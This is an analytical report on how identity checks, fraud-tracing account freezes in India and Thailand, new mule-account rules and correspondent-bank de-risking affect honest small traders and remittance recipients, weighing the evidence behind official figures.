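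The State Bank also reported in 2025 that verification covered 100% of accounts active on digital channels. If banks block unverified customers from those channels, this figure doesn't measure exclusion. A woman who fails the check and goes back to cash is no longer an active digital customer, so coverage stays at 100%.

### Did the checks reduce fraud in Vietnam?

The State Bank credits the campaign with a 59% drop in the number of individual fraud victims and a 52% drop in the number of accounts receiving fraudulent money. Both drops are plausible. A criminal who takes over someone's phone can intercept a one-time code but cannot easily copy the owner's face. Someone who rents out an account must be present for a face scan before the renter can move a large sum.

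But sources give different baselines for the same percentages. VietNamNet measures the falls from levels before 1 July 2024, when the checks began. Lục's *Banking industry cleans up more than 154 million accounts* measures them from the same period of 2024. If that period was January to September, three of its nine months came after the checks began. Neither report gives the number of cases or the amount of money behind the percentages, so it is impossible to tell whether victims' total losses fell as much.

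Other measures started at about the same time, including SIMO, a shared database of suspicious accounts that the State Bank introduced during 2025. SIMO warns customers before they send money to one of these accounts. By September, it had flagged about 600,000 accounts, warned nearly 300,000 customers and blocked transactions worth 1.5 trillion dong ($57 million), according to VOV's *SBV cleans 154 million accounts, blocks US$56.9 million in suspicious transactions*.

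SIMO also reached payments that the face check did not. An executive at the payment-technology company BPC wrote in Asia Times that, by April 2026, more than 1.2 million customers had paused or abandoned a payment after a warning, keeping 4.17 trillion dong from criminals. That averages about 3.5 million dong per customer, well below the 10 million that triggers a biometric check. The total probably overstates the fraud prevented, because some of the abandoned payments may have been legitimate.

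The 10 million dong limit offers a way to separate the effects. If the biometric check caused most of the improvement, fraud should have fallen more among transfers just above the limit than just below it. Fraudsters might also have switched to smaller transfers, in which case fraud would have risen just below the limit. The State Bank could run this comparison with data that banks already hold.

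For now, the falls are reasonable evidence that Vietnam's measures worked in combination, but weak evidence about the effect of the biometric check alone. They don't show how many genuine customers the check stopped. Officials evidently still consider fraud a problem, since Viet Nam News' *Cooling-off period asked for large online transfers to curb fraud* (2026) reports a proposal to delay large transfers as well.

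### A randomised test with food rations

Much better causal evidence comes from *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025), which studies stricter identity checks in an Indian welfare programme. Households in the state of Jharkhand collect subsidised grain from local ration shops. The state began to require a biometric check, normally a fingerprint, against Aadhaar, India's national identity system.

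The researchers worked with the state to randomise which of 132 sub-districts, with about 15 million beneficiaries, introduced the check first. Because the order was random, any later difference between early and late areas should be due to the check and not to, say, a better harvest or more honest officials.

The check did not reduce leakage, the grain that the government pays for but households never receive. It slightly increased the average household's costs of collecting rations. Households that had not already registered an Aadhaar number with the programme lost 10% of their benefits. The average effect on benefits was small, so the average alone would not have revealed this loss.

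In a second reform, the state began using the shops' electronic records to work out how much grain each should have left over, and reduced its next delivery accordingly. Much less grain went missing, but households also received less, because a shopkeeper who had already sold the missing grain could pass the cut on to customers. The evidence for this stage is weaker because it does not come from the same random comparison.

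Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point across the reforms. Corruption fell, but the people who lost their rations had not been stealing grain.

A before-and-after comparison like Vietnam's would have been misleading in Jharkhand. Corruption fell sharply after the new biometric check began, but the check alone did not cause that fall.

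These effects may be larger or smaller in banking. A ration shop checks people in person, and a hungry household has a strong reason to keep trying. A mobile-money customer who fails a check can go back to cash, so more people might give up, but a bank that wants their business has more reason than a ration shop to help them pass. The finding that the loss fell on people with incomplete paperwork is more general, and the same could easily happen at a bank.

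### Accounts that lapse when paperwork is missing

Indian banks must update customers' KYC records periodically, so passing an identity check once may not be enough. In 2025 the Reserve Bank of India noted a large backlog of these updates, including for accounts that receive welfare payments and accounts under PMJDY, a government programme of basic accounts for people without a bank. Legality Simplified's *RBI directions for easing Updation/ Periodic Updation of KYC*, a summary of the new directions, does not give the number of overdue accounts.

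The Reserve Bank requires banks to keep allowing all transactions by low-risk customers for a year after an update falls due, or until 30 June 2026 if that is later, while monitoring their accounts. A customer whose update fell due in March 2024 had until the end of June 2026, and one whose update fell due in March 2026 has until March 2027.

Banks also have to send at least three notices before the due date and three reminders afterwards, including at least one letter in each set. A customer can update her records through a bank's local agent after a biometric check, instead of travelling to a branch. That helps people in remote villages, but not someone whose fingerprints the agent's scanner cannot read. The grace period only postpones the problem for her unless she can prove her identity another way.

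Nigeria took a harder line in December 2023, when its central bank ordered banks to restrict accounts without a national identity number or a Bank Verification Number, which links a person's biometric data to their bank accounts. The restrictions on funded accounts took effect in 2024 and applied even to the most basic tier of account, which people could previously open without either number.

One person can hold several accounts under one identity number, so subtracting the numbers issued from the accounts open does not show how many people were affected. A useful count would separate people who had a number but had not linked it to their account from people who had never obtained one. The first group could often link it with a phone or a visit to the bank, but the second had to enrol with a government agency first and could not spend the money in their accounts until they did.

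## Freezing accounts that received stolen money

A customer who has passed every identity check can still lose access to her money because of a crime she knew nothing about. When stolen money is correctly traced to the vegetable trader's account, banks and police may freeze far more than the thief paid her and keep it frozen for months.

### How a trace spreads

In India, tracing starts when a victim reports a fraud to a national helpline or website. The report goes into the Citizen Financial Cyber Fraud Reporting and Management System (CFCFRMS), a government platform that connects the police with banks. Kushwaha (2026) explains in *Problem With CFCFRMS* that software then follows the money from account to account and marks as much of the disputed sum as it can find. Banks hold the marked money or freeze the accounts.

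Investigators call each step along the stolen money's trail a layer. Suppose a thief splits the money between three accounts, and each account that receives a share pays three more. The first layer has 3 accounts, the second has 9 and the sixth has 729. The early accounts probably belong to mules, who pass the money on quickly. But eventually somebody spends it, and after that the recipients may be mostly shopkeepers and their suppliers.

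Each account receives less as the money spreads. If the victim lost ₹100,000 (roughly $1,100) and every account splits all it receives equally among three others, each account in the sixth layer gets ₹137, and each of the 59,049 accounts in the tenth layer gets less than ₹2. In practice, the money spreads less evenly. Some thieves withdraw cash, which ends the trail, and several branches may lead to the same wholesaler.

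Even so, The Mainstream's *High Court ruling offers relief to small traders* (2026) reports that tracing the money from a ₹44.3 million fraud in October 2025 led to freezes on nearly 36,000 accounts in several Indian states. Most of the holders had received the money unknowingly. The stolen sum averages about ₹1,230 per account, or less than $15.

An architecture firm that asked Kushwaha for help was in layers 9 and 10 of one trail. Its bank had put a hold on more than ₹1.35 million without notice. One of the two flagged transactions was an advance from a genuine client. The other was a transfer from the firm's own account, and that transfer had apparently added a layer to the trail.

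Stolen money mixes with the other money in an account, so a trace also needs a rule for deciding which payments contain it. Suppose the trader has $90 of her own, receives $10 of stolen money and pays a supplier $50. If the stolen money is treated as leaving first, the supplier has all $10 of it. If it is treated as leaving in proportion to the balance, the supplier has $5, and if it is treated as leaving last, the supplier has none. A system that marked every later recipient would include many people who hold none of the victim's money.

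### Tracing and mule detection

An account can be frozen after a trace or after a machine-learning model flags it as a likely mule account. A trace follows recorded payments from a reported theft, while a detection model looks for accounts that behave like mule accounts and can flag one before any victim complains. Such models include OCBC's in Singapore and MuleHunter.AI, a tool from the Reserve Bank of India's innovation arm.

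The two methods also make different mistakes. A trace becomes weaker evidence of guilt with each layer, while a model can flag somebody who never received any stolen money. A single accuracy figure for a tool like MuleHunter.AI would be a poor measure of how often that happens, because if one account in 1,000 belonged to a mule, a tool that never flagged anybody would be 99.9% accurate.

Banks can combine the methods, which brings more accounts under suspicion. In September 2026 the Reserve Bank proposed rules under which a bank's monitoring software could flag a payment because it was linked to an account already reported as a mule. *The Power to Freeze Money, and the Governance to Wield It* (Gupta, 2026) cites a press report that an Indian registry of suspects contained 3.29 million mule accounts by June 2026. If each had paid ten different honest people, nearly 33 million people would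 be linked to a listed account.

### Holding one payment or the whole account

If the trader has $200 in her account and $10 of it is stolen, a hold on the disputed sum leaves her $190 to buy stock, while a freeze on the whole account leaves her nothing. Even the smaller hold can harm her. She has already handed over the vegetables, so if the bank returns the $10 to the victim, she bears the loss instead. If she has already spent the stolen money, the bank holds $10 of her other earnings.

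Freezing the whole account makes more sense when it belongs to a mule, because more stolen money may be on its way and a hold on one payment would let a gang keep using the account. The choice should therefore depend on whether there are grounds to suspect the person or only the payment. Tracing the money is not enough to decide this, because it does not reveal what the recipient knew.

### Thailand in September 2025

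Thailand's rules were supposed to affect only the traced money. In The Nation's *DES explains money trail suspension, not account seizure* (2025), the digital ministry says that banks suspend only the sum that came from a suspicious account, under a 2025 decree on technology crime, and that the rest of the account remains usable. A full freeze requires a formal seizure order under the criminal procedure code.

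In mid-September 2025, shop owners, street vendors and other workers complained on social media that banks had frozen their accounts without warning, according to Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025). People queued at cash machines because they feared their accounts would be next. A pork satay seller in Nakhon Ratchasima and a chicken-rice shop in Chanthaburi put up signs refusing transfers. Market vendors in Surin were also worried but kept taking QR payments because most of their customers no longer carried cash.

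These descriptions may conflict less than they seem to. If a vendor's small balance is mostly one traced payment, holding that payment leaves her with almost nothing to spend. Some banks may also have frozen more than the rules required.

The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025) reports that banks suspended about 10,000 accounts between 7 and 11 September, which the authorities said was not a significant increase. Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* (2025) gives 10,000 as the weekly average for the month. The panic therefore seems to have come more from publicity about the suspensions than from a sudden rise in their number.

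Fear of account freezes affected many more people than the freezes themselves. Thairath Online's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Bank of Thailand, the central bank, attributed the previous September's abnormal withdrawals to worries about freezes. People withdrew cash to hold and spend, and many merchants took more of their payments in cash. Payment habits returned to normal by October.

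Faster releases may have contributed to the quick recovery. Customers had previously waited three to seven days. The new guidelines gave banks four hours, or at most one working day, to release an innocent customer's account after the customer contacted them. Officials reviewed cases daily at 11 a.m., 3 p.m. and 7 p.m. Banks also had to tell customers about a suspension the same night and explain what to do. If the police found no grounds for a formal seizure within seven days, the suspension would end.

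It is unclear how many of the suspended customers were honest. Officials reviewed just over 100 cases on 14 September and released only 11. The Nation reports that most of the others had a direct link to the stolen money, which suggests that most suspensions were correct. Pattaya Mail, however, quotes a central bank official who blamed "verification limitations" for the low number of releases, which suggests that officials had been unable to check.

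Even the first explanation doesn't show that the other holders were guilty, because an honest seller whose customer paid with stolen money is also directly linked to it. The digital ministry gave somewhat better evidence. More than 1,300 people had asked for their accounts to be released, but only 300 had given the necessary details. Officials released the accounts of about 10% of those 300 and said the rest showed behaviour consistent with mule accounts. They may be right, but a market trader's normal account activity can also look like a mule's.

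The ministry also said most of the suspect transactions involved hundreds of thousands or millions of baht, not the small sums typical of small businesses. Yet the central bank gave priority to unfreezing merchants' accounts and accounts holding 100 to 500 baht (roughly $3 to $16). Small accounts may have been a minority of those suspended, but there were evidently enough to need a special effort.

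### From suspending money to blocking people

By August 2026 the Thai government was drafting criteria under which banks would suspend every account an identified mule held at any bank and refuse to open new ones. According to Thairath Online's *Government Advances Crackdown on Mule Accounts to Expedite Victims Refunds* (2026), banks would also freeze high-risk accounts before any victim had reported a crime. Separate rules, due to take effect on 12 August, would let victims claim refunds without a court order.

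One reason to target people as well as payments is that a mule who loses one account can open another. A bank that waits for a report will also often find the account empty. But a mistake about a person does much more harm than a mistake about a payment. An honest trader who loses a 500-baht sale can keep working, but if every bank blocks her at once, she has no account left. A government spokesperson accepted that the measures might affect innocent people and advised them to call a hotline, after which the bank would review the case.

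Thailand already uses graded lists of suspected mules. *SEC sets new standards to combat mule accounts in digital asset businesses*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes the black, dark grey and light grey lists in the rules for firms that trade cryptocurrency and similar assets. Existing customers on the light grey list can keep using the service if they pass closer checks on who they are and where their money comes from (enhanced due diligence). Customers on the other two lists cannot make deposits or withdrawals until the authorities remove their names.

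New applicants are worse off, because firms must reject anyone on any of the lists, including the light grey one. The enhanced checks also require a video call or similar contact, and firms must find out whether the customer's mobile service is prepaid or on contract. The summary gives no guidance on how firms should use this information. If they treated a prepaid SIM as a bad sign, they would penalise many people for being poor.

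### Small payments and long freezes in India

Thai customers mostly worried about losing access for days, but freezes in India have lasted many months. In November 2024 a nursery owner in Faridabad sold a plant and a flower pot to a stranger, who paid ₹150 (less than $2) through UPI, India's instant-payment system. A few days later his bank blocked the account because police in another state had linked the payment to a fraud, although nobody had accused him of anything.

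According to The Mainstream, the freeze lasted more than a year and cut him off from over ₹100,000, more than 600 times the disputed payment. He repeatedly visited local police and cybercrime offices without success. He went to the High Court in January 2025, so he was apparently already seeking its help for most of the freeze. A garment seller in Mumbai similarly lost access to an account after receiving ₹2,000.

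Freezes like these were once routine. Kushwaha reports that banks often froze an entire account holding hundreds of thousands of rupees over a disputed sum as small as ₹10. Cybercrime officials cited by The Mainstream say hundreds of small shopkeepers complain every month. Kushwaha estimates that thousands of innocent people are affected each day, but gives no supporting data.

A complaint can also come from an ordinary dispute. In *Kailash Chand Sondhi versus National Cyber Crime Co-ordination Center* (Delhi High Court, 2026), a man had received ₹20,000 from a customer for visa-related services. After a disagreement, the customer reported him on the national cybercrime portal, and police had two of his accounts frozen. According to his petition, six months passed without the police registering a case against him or calling him in for questioning.

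### What the courts allowed

The Delhi court ruled in May 2026 that the police could not freeze the man's accounts indefinitely without any inquiry. It lifted the freezes but kept a hold on ₹20,000. The judge relied on an earlier ruling that blanket freezes are "manifestly arbitrary", particularly when the account holder is not a suspect.

Other courts reached similar conclusions. Upadhyay (2026), in *Allahabad High Court Directs Banks To Follow MHA SOP For Frozen Accounts*, describes a building materials supplier who could not pay his own suppliers because one disputed payment of ₹36,000 had led to freezes on his accounts at several banks. In August 2026 the court ordered the release of everything except the ₹36,000. It had already ruled in February that police must name the amount they want held and inform a magistrate.

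In *Rajasthan High Court lays down rules to prevent indiscriminate freezing*, Thyagarajan reports on a group of cases in which some disputed payments were below ₹100. The court told investigators to record what connects an account to the offence and normally to hold only the disputed amount. It allowed wider freezes for specific reasons, such as repeated suspicious transactions, signs that the account holder knowingly took part, or difficulty separating stolen money from the rest.

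These rulings agree on how much of an account to hold, but less clearly on who must approve the hold. The court in the nursery owner's case required a magistrate's order before a freeze. The Allahabad court let police request a hold on a named sum as long as they informed a magistrate. The two positions are compatible if a magistrate's order is required only for freezing whole accounts.

None of the rulings settles what happens to the disputed money. The building supplier could trade again, but he could not use the ₹36,000, which may have been payment for real work or goods. Going to court is also impractical for small sums, since a lawyer would cost far more than the ₹150 in the nursery owner's case. The Allahabad court complained that petitions about frozen accounts had "flooded" it. The people who filed them probably had more money at stake, or more confidence in the courts, than the average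 market trader.

### The Home Ministry's procedure and its gaps

On 2 January 2026, India's Home Ministry issued a procedure intended to provide a cheaper remedy. According to Kushwaha, authorities should normally hold only the disputed sum and freeze a whole account only in exceptional cases. For frauds below ₹50,000 (roughly $550), a bank should lift a freeze within 90 days unless a court has ordered the freeze to continue.

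The procedure also gave customers a way to complain. According to Upadhyay, the customer goes to her bank, which checks her identity and transactions and, where appropriate, submits her complaint to an online system within seven calendar days. The investigating officer then considers it, a district officer reviews it, and the customer can appeal to a state officer. Kushwaha adds that a complaint moves up a level automatically if nobody responds within 15 days.

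For a trader with a wrongly frozen account, this is a clear improvement on having to sue. But 90 days is a long time to live without an account, and the ₹50,000 limit may protect fewer people than it seems to. Kushwaha's description doesn't make clear whether the limit refers to the sum traced to each account or to the victim's total loss. If it refers to the total loss, a seller who received ₹150 from a fraud of ₹1 million would have no deadline.

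Kushwaha also finds five gaps:

- The procedure is an instruction to officials, not a law. Banks have tended to obey police requests that do not comply with it, though Kushwaha believes compliance is improving.
- Nobody has to notify the customer, who usually discovers the freeze when a payment fails.
- A customer in one state may have to deal with police and courts in another, where the victim lives.
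- Cases above ₹50,000 have no fixed date for review, so a freeze can last as long as the investigation.
- Bank branches often cannot or will not identify the authority that requested the freeze, so the customer does not know whom to contact.

Kushwaha proposes that banks send a written notice within 48 hours, that a central office handle cases across state borders, and that police get a judge's approval for any hold beyond 90 days. These are one lawyer's views, and people who have no trouble getting their money released rarely go to a lawyer. But the court cases show the same problems with notice, distance and delay.

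On 4 August 2026 the Supreme Court told the Reserve Bank to write a procedure for suspected accounts within four weeks, according to The Hitavada's *SC issues directions against cyber scams* (2026). The case was about "digital arrest" scams, in which fraudsters pose as officials and frighten victims into paying. The court also told the states to put the complaints system into use quickly. People with frozen accounts should normally try that system first, but they can still go to court.

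The court asked for figures on complaints received and resolved, by state and by bank. If the authorities publish them, outsiders could see for the first time which banks and police forces leave people waiting, though the figures would not include anyone who never complained.

### The Reserve Bank's deadlines

The Reserve Bank published draft directions in September 2026 and the final version on 27 November. The final version takes effect on 1 July 2027, though a bank can apply it earlier. Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026) describes the draft, and webindia123's *RBI issues new norms for payment banks to tackle money mule accounts* (2026) gives the final deadlines for payments banks, which offer basic accounts but do not lend. Gupta gives the same deadlines for urban co-operative banks.

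| | September draft | Final directions |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for a hold | Monitoring software flags a payment of ₹1,000 or more, or the bank suspects a mule account | The bank judges a payment or account highly suspicious, and a more senior level approves the hold |
| Whole-account holds | Only as a last resort, in exceptional circumstances | Banks must not apply them mechanically |
| Notice to the customer | Immediately | Promptly by digital message, or otherwise by the end of the next working day |
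| Customer's time to explain | 20 days | 7 calendar days |
| Bank's time to decide | 10 days from the explanation, or 30 days from the hold if there is none | 7 calendar days from the explanation |
| If the police give no instruction | The bank releases the money on the 31st day after reporting the case to them | The same, provided that the bank is satisfied with its enhanced due diligence |

Some coverage still gives the old time limits. EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026) reports the final rules, which cover six types of bank, but the only time limits it includes are 20 days to explain and a 60-day maximum, which it says are from the draft.

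The 30-day limit in the final directions starts when the bank reports the case to the police, not when it places the hold. If the customer and the bank each take their full seven days, and the bank then reports the case at once, the customer gets her money back about 45 days after the hold began. The draft's maximum was 60 days. Gupta writes that the final version shortens every phase, but the wait for the police is the same in both versions.

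The final version is also weaker in one respect. Under the draft, the hold would have ended if the bank heard nothing from the police. Now the bank must also be satisfied with its checks on the account, and if it isn't, the reported rules set no date by which the hold must end. An open-ended hold may be sensible for an account that still looks like a mule's, but an honest trader with few documents may also find it hard to satisfy the bank.

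The shorter time to explain has a similar drawback. A customer who can explain the payment on the first day will get a decision within about a week, but a vegetable seller may have no invoice and may not understand the notice. If she misses the seven-day deadline, the bank must report her to the police, according to Gupta. The bank could reduce this risk by accepting simple evidence, such as a call to her usual supplier or a record of similar sales.

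The draft directions defined a mule account as one used on behalf of another person. The final directions, quoted in Business Standard's *RBI allows banks to place debit holds on highly suspicious transactions* (2026), define a highly suspicious account more broadly. It can also be one that a person uses on her own behalf and that receives stolen money, "knowingly or unknowingly". An honest trader's account could therefore meet the definition if her bank considers it suspicious enough. But the directions add that a suspicious transaction does not always make the whole account highly suspicious.

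The draft's minimum of ₹1,000 would have excluded payments like the ₹150 for the plant and pot, but not the Mumbai seller's ₹2,000. Reports of the final directions mention no minimum. They describe a duty to reduce the risk of flagging genuine customers, but give no figure for how many mistakes are acceptable.

Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) illustrates the draft with an account that normally receives a monthly salary of ₹50,000 and suddenly passes on several unusual payments for strangers. This is a fair example of a mule account, but an easy one, because the change is obvious against a steady salary. A trader whose income varies from week to week will be much harder for the monitoring software to assess.

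The Reserve Bank's deadlines apply to holds that banks place on their own judgement. Holds that the police request after a trace seem to remain under the Home Ministry's procedure. Someone in the nursery owner's position might therefore benefit little from the new deadlines, although he had one of the longest waits.

Banks also differ in their ability to make these decisions. Gupta points out that a large bank can run a fraud desk day and night, while a small co-operative bank cannot, and worries that small banks will treat the checks as a formality. A customer who complains may wait a further 30 days for an answer. For every hold, banks must record the reasons and dates and keep those records for five years, so the Reserve Bank could later check which banks hold honest customers' money longest.

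### Whether speed justifies a long hold

A bank has good reason to hold suspected stolen money before hearing from the customer who received it. The money can pass through several accounts within minutes, so if the recipient is a mule, asking for an explanation first gives them time to empty the account. Waiting for a court order would give them even longer.

Acting quickly after a report can recover only part of the loss, however. Thai victims take about 20 hours on average to realise what has happened and report it, according to a central bank official quoted by Khaosod English. By then, most of the money may have moved through several accounts. The official said this delay was why the authorities had to "cast a wide net". But freezing more accounts affects more people who had nothing to do with the theft, so a late report is also a reason to check each recipient more carefully.

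A bank hold stops the money from moving, and Kushwaha observes that the urgency ends as soon as the system has marked it. Any further delay needs another justification, such as an active investigation. In the Delhi case, the man said that police had neither registered a case nor questioned him in six months.

A rough calculation shows how long a hold might be worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the account holder is a mule, A the money that the hold protects and c the cost to an honest holder of each day without access. The harm from the hold equals its expected benefit after:

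days = (p × A) / ((1 − p) × c)

Suppose a bank freezes the trader's whole account over a $20 payment, and the freeze costs her $10 a day in lost trade. If there is a 10% chance that she is a mule, the freeze does more harm than good after about five hours. If the chance is 90%, the freeze is worthwhile for 18 days. Holding only the $20 might cost her $1 a day, so a hold of about two days would be justified even if the chance were 10%.

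This calculation assumes that an honest seller should keep what the thief paid her. It also leaves out future crimes that a freeze might prevent, so the limit it gives is too short for real mules. Large sums can justify much longer holds. With $10,000 at stake, a 10% chance of guilt and a cost of $10 a day, the limit is 111 days. But in the outer layers of a trace, both the sums and the probability of guilt tend to be small, so anything longer than a brief hold is hard to justify.

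Thailand's experience suggests that much of the usual delay is avoidable. After the public complained, the authorities cut the promised release time from days to hours by reviewing cases three times a day. They used simple checks of whether the account's activity looked normal and whether its holder was on a watchlist. Such quick checks may release some mule accounts by mistake. The Thai announcements do not include the number of released accounts later found to be involved in fraud, which is needed to judge whether the faster reviews were accurate.

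It also matters whether a freeze ends if officials do nothing. In the older Indian cases, it continued until the customer persuaded somebody to end it. Under Thailand's seven-day limit, the police must find evidence to keep the money frozen for longer. India's new directions fall between the two, because the hold ends if the police don't respond, but only if the bank is satisfied. Bank employees may prefer to keep the hold in place, because they may have to explain to the police why they released a mule's money, but will probably hear only from the customer if they keep an honest trader waiting another week.

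## When foreign banks cut off whole countries and sectors

De-risking by foreign banks can stop the trader from receiving the money her brother sends home, even if no bank suspects either of them. Banks began cutting off whole countries and industries in the early 2010s, largely because they feared penalties under AML rules and sanctions. Most of this de-risking has had nothing to do with AI, but software that rates risk by country could repeat the pattern.

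### How $200 gets home

Suppose the trader's brother pays $200 to a money-transfer company in the country where he works. The company has an account at a local bank, the sending bank. The trader's mobile-money operator keeps its customers' money at a bank in her country, the receiving bank. The two banks hold no accounts with each other, so they cannot settle the payment directly, but both have dollar accounts at a large bank in New York, which is their correspondent.

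The sending bank sends a payment message, usually over SWIFT, the messaging network most banks use. Ignoring fees, the New York bank takes $200 from the sending bank's account and adds it to the receiving bank's. The receiving bank credits the operator, which raises the balance on the trader's phone. She sends $50 to her mother, who collects it in cash from an agent in her village. In practice, the money-transfer company may pay the trader at once from funds it already holds in her country, then settle many customers' transfers in one large bank payment.

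Smets (2025) explains in *Cross-border payments*, a speech for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), that each bank in the chain has to check the payment for sanctions and money laundering. The New York bank has never met the brother or the trader and relies partly on the other banks' checks, but US authorities may punish it if criminal money gets through.

The chain can break if the sending bank closes the accounts of all money-transfer companies, or if the New York bank stops serving banks in the trader's country.

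### When a relationship stops paying

A correspondent earns a small fee on each payment it handles for a foreign bank. It also spends a roughly fixed amount each year checking that bank's owners, customers and controls, and it risks a penalty if those controls fail. It has a financial reason to leave when:

n × f < F + n × r × L

Here n is the number of payments per year, f is the fee per payment after handling costs, F is the fixed cost of compliance, r is the chance that a payment leads to a penalty, and L is the size of that penalty. The reasoning is similar to that behind the cost-minimising threshold for a single customer, but the decision covers all of the foreign bank's customers at once.

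Suppose the fee is $5, the fixed cost is $80,000 and one payment in a billion leads to a penalty. The table compares two foreign banks whose customers are equally honest.

| | Small country's bank | Large country's bank |
|---|---|---|
| Payments a year | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| Fee income | $100,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Fixed cost of compliance | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Expected cost of a $500 million penalty | $10,000 | $200,000 |
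| Correspondent's yearly profit | $10,000 | $1,720,000 |
| Expected cost of a $2 billion penalty | $40,000 | $800,000 |
| Correspondent's yearly profit | −$20,000 | $1,120,000 |

When the likely penalty rises from $500 million to $2 billion, the correspondent starts losing money on the small bank and drops it, even though the small bank's customers have not changed. It keeps the large bank, which is still 20 times as likely to bring a penalty, because the large bank's fees easily cover the fixed cost.

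The correspondent could instead charge the small bank $6 a payment, which would exactly cover its costs. Stricter enforcement can therefore make payments more expensive without ending them.

Blacklisting both countries would hurt the small bank more. If the correspondent then doubled its estimate of r for both banks, it would expect to lose $60,000 a year on the small one but still earn $320,000 on the large one.

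Penalties rose steeply. US authorities fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion in June 2014 for violating sanctions on Sudan, Cuba and Iran, according to *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023). The bank had set aside only $1.1 billion for litigation. The previous record was HSBC's $1.9 billion fine for money laundering in 2012.

Borchert and colleagues also surveyed 91 banks in 28 economies, mostly in Eastern Europe, Central Asia and North Africa, about why correspondents had withdrawn. For 37%, the main reason was that the business did not justify the cost of extra checks, and for 32% it was stricter enforcement of money laundering and terrorist financing rules. Only 3% thought lower demand from their own customers was an important reason. These banks depend on correspondents and may prefer to blame regulation rather than their own weak controls.

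Penalties appear less important in a survey of banks by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) reports that about 40% of the banks cited a change of business strategy as a reason for ending relationships. About a third said the relationships were no longer profitable, because of the required checks or for other economic reasons, and 22% cited compliance or reputation. The reasons overlap, since a bank that fears a fine will spend more on checks, which may make the business unprofitable.

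### Which countries lost links

The standard measure is the number of active correspondents. If banks in one country exchange SWIFT messages with three American banks in a given period, that country has three active correspondents in the United States. The total counts an American bank once for each country it deals with, so it measures links between banks and countries rather than the number of correspondent banks.

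Rice and von Peter found that this total fell by 20% between 2011 and 2018. The number of corridors, meaning pairs of countries with at least one payment from the first to the second, fell by about 9%, from 10,800 to 9,800. Banks often cut one of several links to a country and left others in place.

The most recent detailed counts are for 2022, when the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a group of central banks, ended its annual review. Trade Treasury Payments, a trade publication, puts the worldwide fall between 2011 and 2022 at about a quarter. The CPMI's regional figures (2023) suggest a larger fall, because every region except Northern America lost at least 30%, rounded to the nearest whole percent.

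Some of the smallest economies lost the largest shares of their correspondent banks. Measured by where their banks send payments, the number of active correspondents fell by 63% in Melanesia, which includes Fiji and Vanuatu, by 54% in Polynesia and by 52% in the Caribbean. Poverty does not explain the pattern, since Western Africa lost 23% and Middle Africa 21%, only slightly more than the 19% in Northern America.

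Figures for single countries are less reliable. The CPMI gives Fiji's loss as 66% in one table and 34% in another, and St Lucia's as 57% and 17%. The tables may cover different periods or use different counting methods, but an article that quotes only the larger figure could greatly exaggerate a country's isolation.

To find out why some countries lost more than others, Rice and von Peter compared each country's loss of correspondent banks between 2012 and 2018 with its growth, trade, size, perceived corruption and AML record. That record included whether the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international AML standards, had listed the country for weak controls. Countries that FATF repeatedly listed as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more of their correspondents, while shorter spells on its list of monitored countries had little or no effect. Countries seen as more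 corrupt also tended to lose more, and those with more growth and trade tended to lose less. FATF revised its standards in 2025 to encourage simpler checks where risks are low.

Correspondent banks therefore did not withdraw at random, and regulators wanted some of these withdrawals. But a country's average is weak evidence about one vegetable trader. The researchers also could not tell whether correspondents had examined each local bank closely or avoided the whole country. They warn that their method may miss cases in which banks "put countries in the same basket".

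Country size mattered little in this comparison, which seems to contradict the break-even example. The CPMI's later figures show a similar pattern. Economies below $10 billion and those between $10 billion and $100 billion both lost an average of 20% of their correspondents. Those between $100 billion and $1 trillion lost 22%, and only the 15 largest economies lost a clearly smaller share, 12%.

The example still holds in a narrower form. Its fixed cost applies to each foreign bank, and a large economy can contain many small banks that bring in too little revenue to be worth keeping. The same percentage loss can also do more harm in a country with few links. A country with 200 links that loses a fifth of them still has 160, but a country with five is left with four, and one more closure may leave some of its banks with no correspondent.

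Rice and von Peter also found that countries where more people paid bills by mobile phone lost fewer correspondents. Their estimate implies that a country where 19% of people did so, as in Kenya, would lose about 12% of its correspondents instead of the average 24%. Mobile payments might create business that correspondents want to keep, but they may also be more common in countries that were doing well for other reasons.

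### What exporters lost

The clearest evidence of harm concerns exporting firms, not families who receive remittances. Borchert and colleagues asked banks in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey when they had lost correspondent banks, then mapped the branches of the banks they surveyed. They compared two groups of similar exporters, those in towns where at least one bank with a local branch had lost a correspondent and those in towns where none had yet. The matched sample had 23,751 firms.

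Firms in the affected towns were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export in the year of the loss and 35 points less likely four years later. After two years their export revenue was 53% lower than that of the comparison firms. Higher sales at home made up only part of the difference. Their workforces were 3.3% smaller within a year and 11.8% smaller after four. So some people lost jobs because a foreign bank had left, even if they had never sent money abroad.

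The design depends on the two sets of firms following similar paths before the closures. The main method showed no sign of a difference, although a second method showed small ones. It also helps that firms did not simply move to a bank that still had correspondents, because easy switching should have kept the losses small and brief.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (IPP Media, 2024), a column by two of the researchers, gives revised estimates that compare firms by whether their own main bank had lost a correspondent. After four years, affected firms were 20 percentage points less likely to export, rather than 35 as first estimated, and export revenue was 57% lower. The effects were largest for small and young firms and for clients of banks that had few correspondents to begin with.

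*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used SWIFT data to study countries added to a "greylist" of high-risk jurisdictions, and found much milder effects. The number of payments these countries received from abroad fell by up to 10%, but the number they sent did not change. The paper found only limited evidence of an effect on trade.

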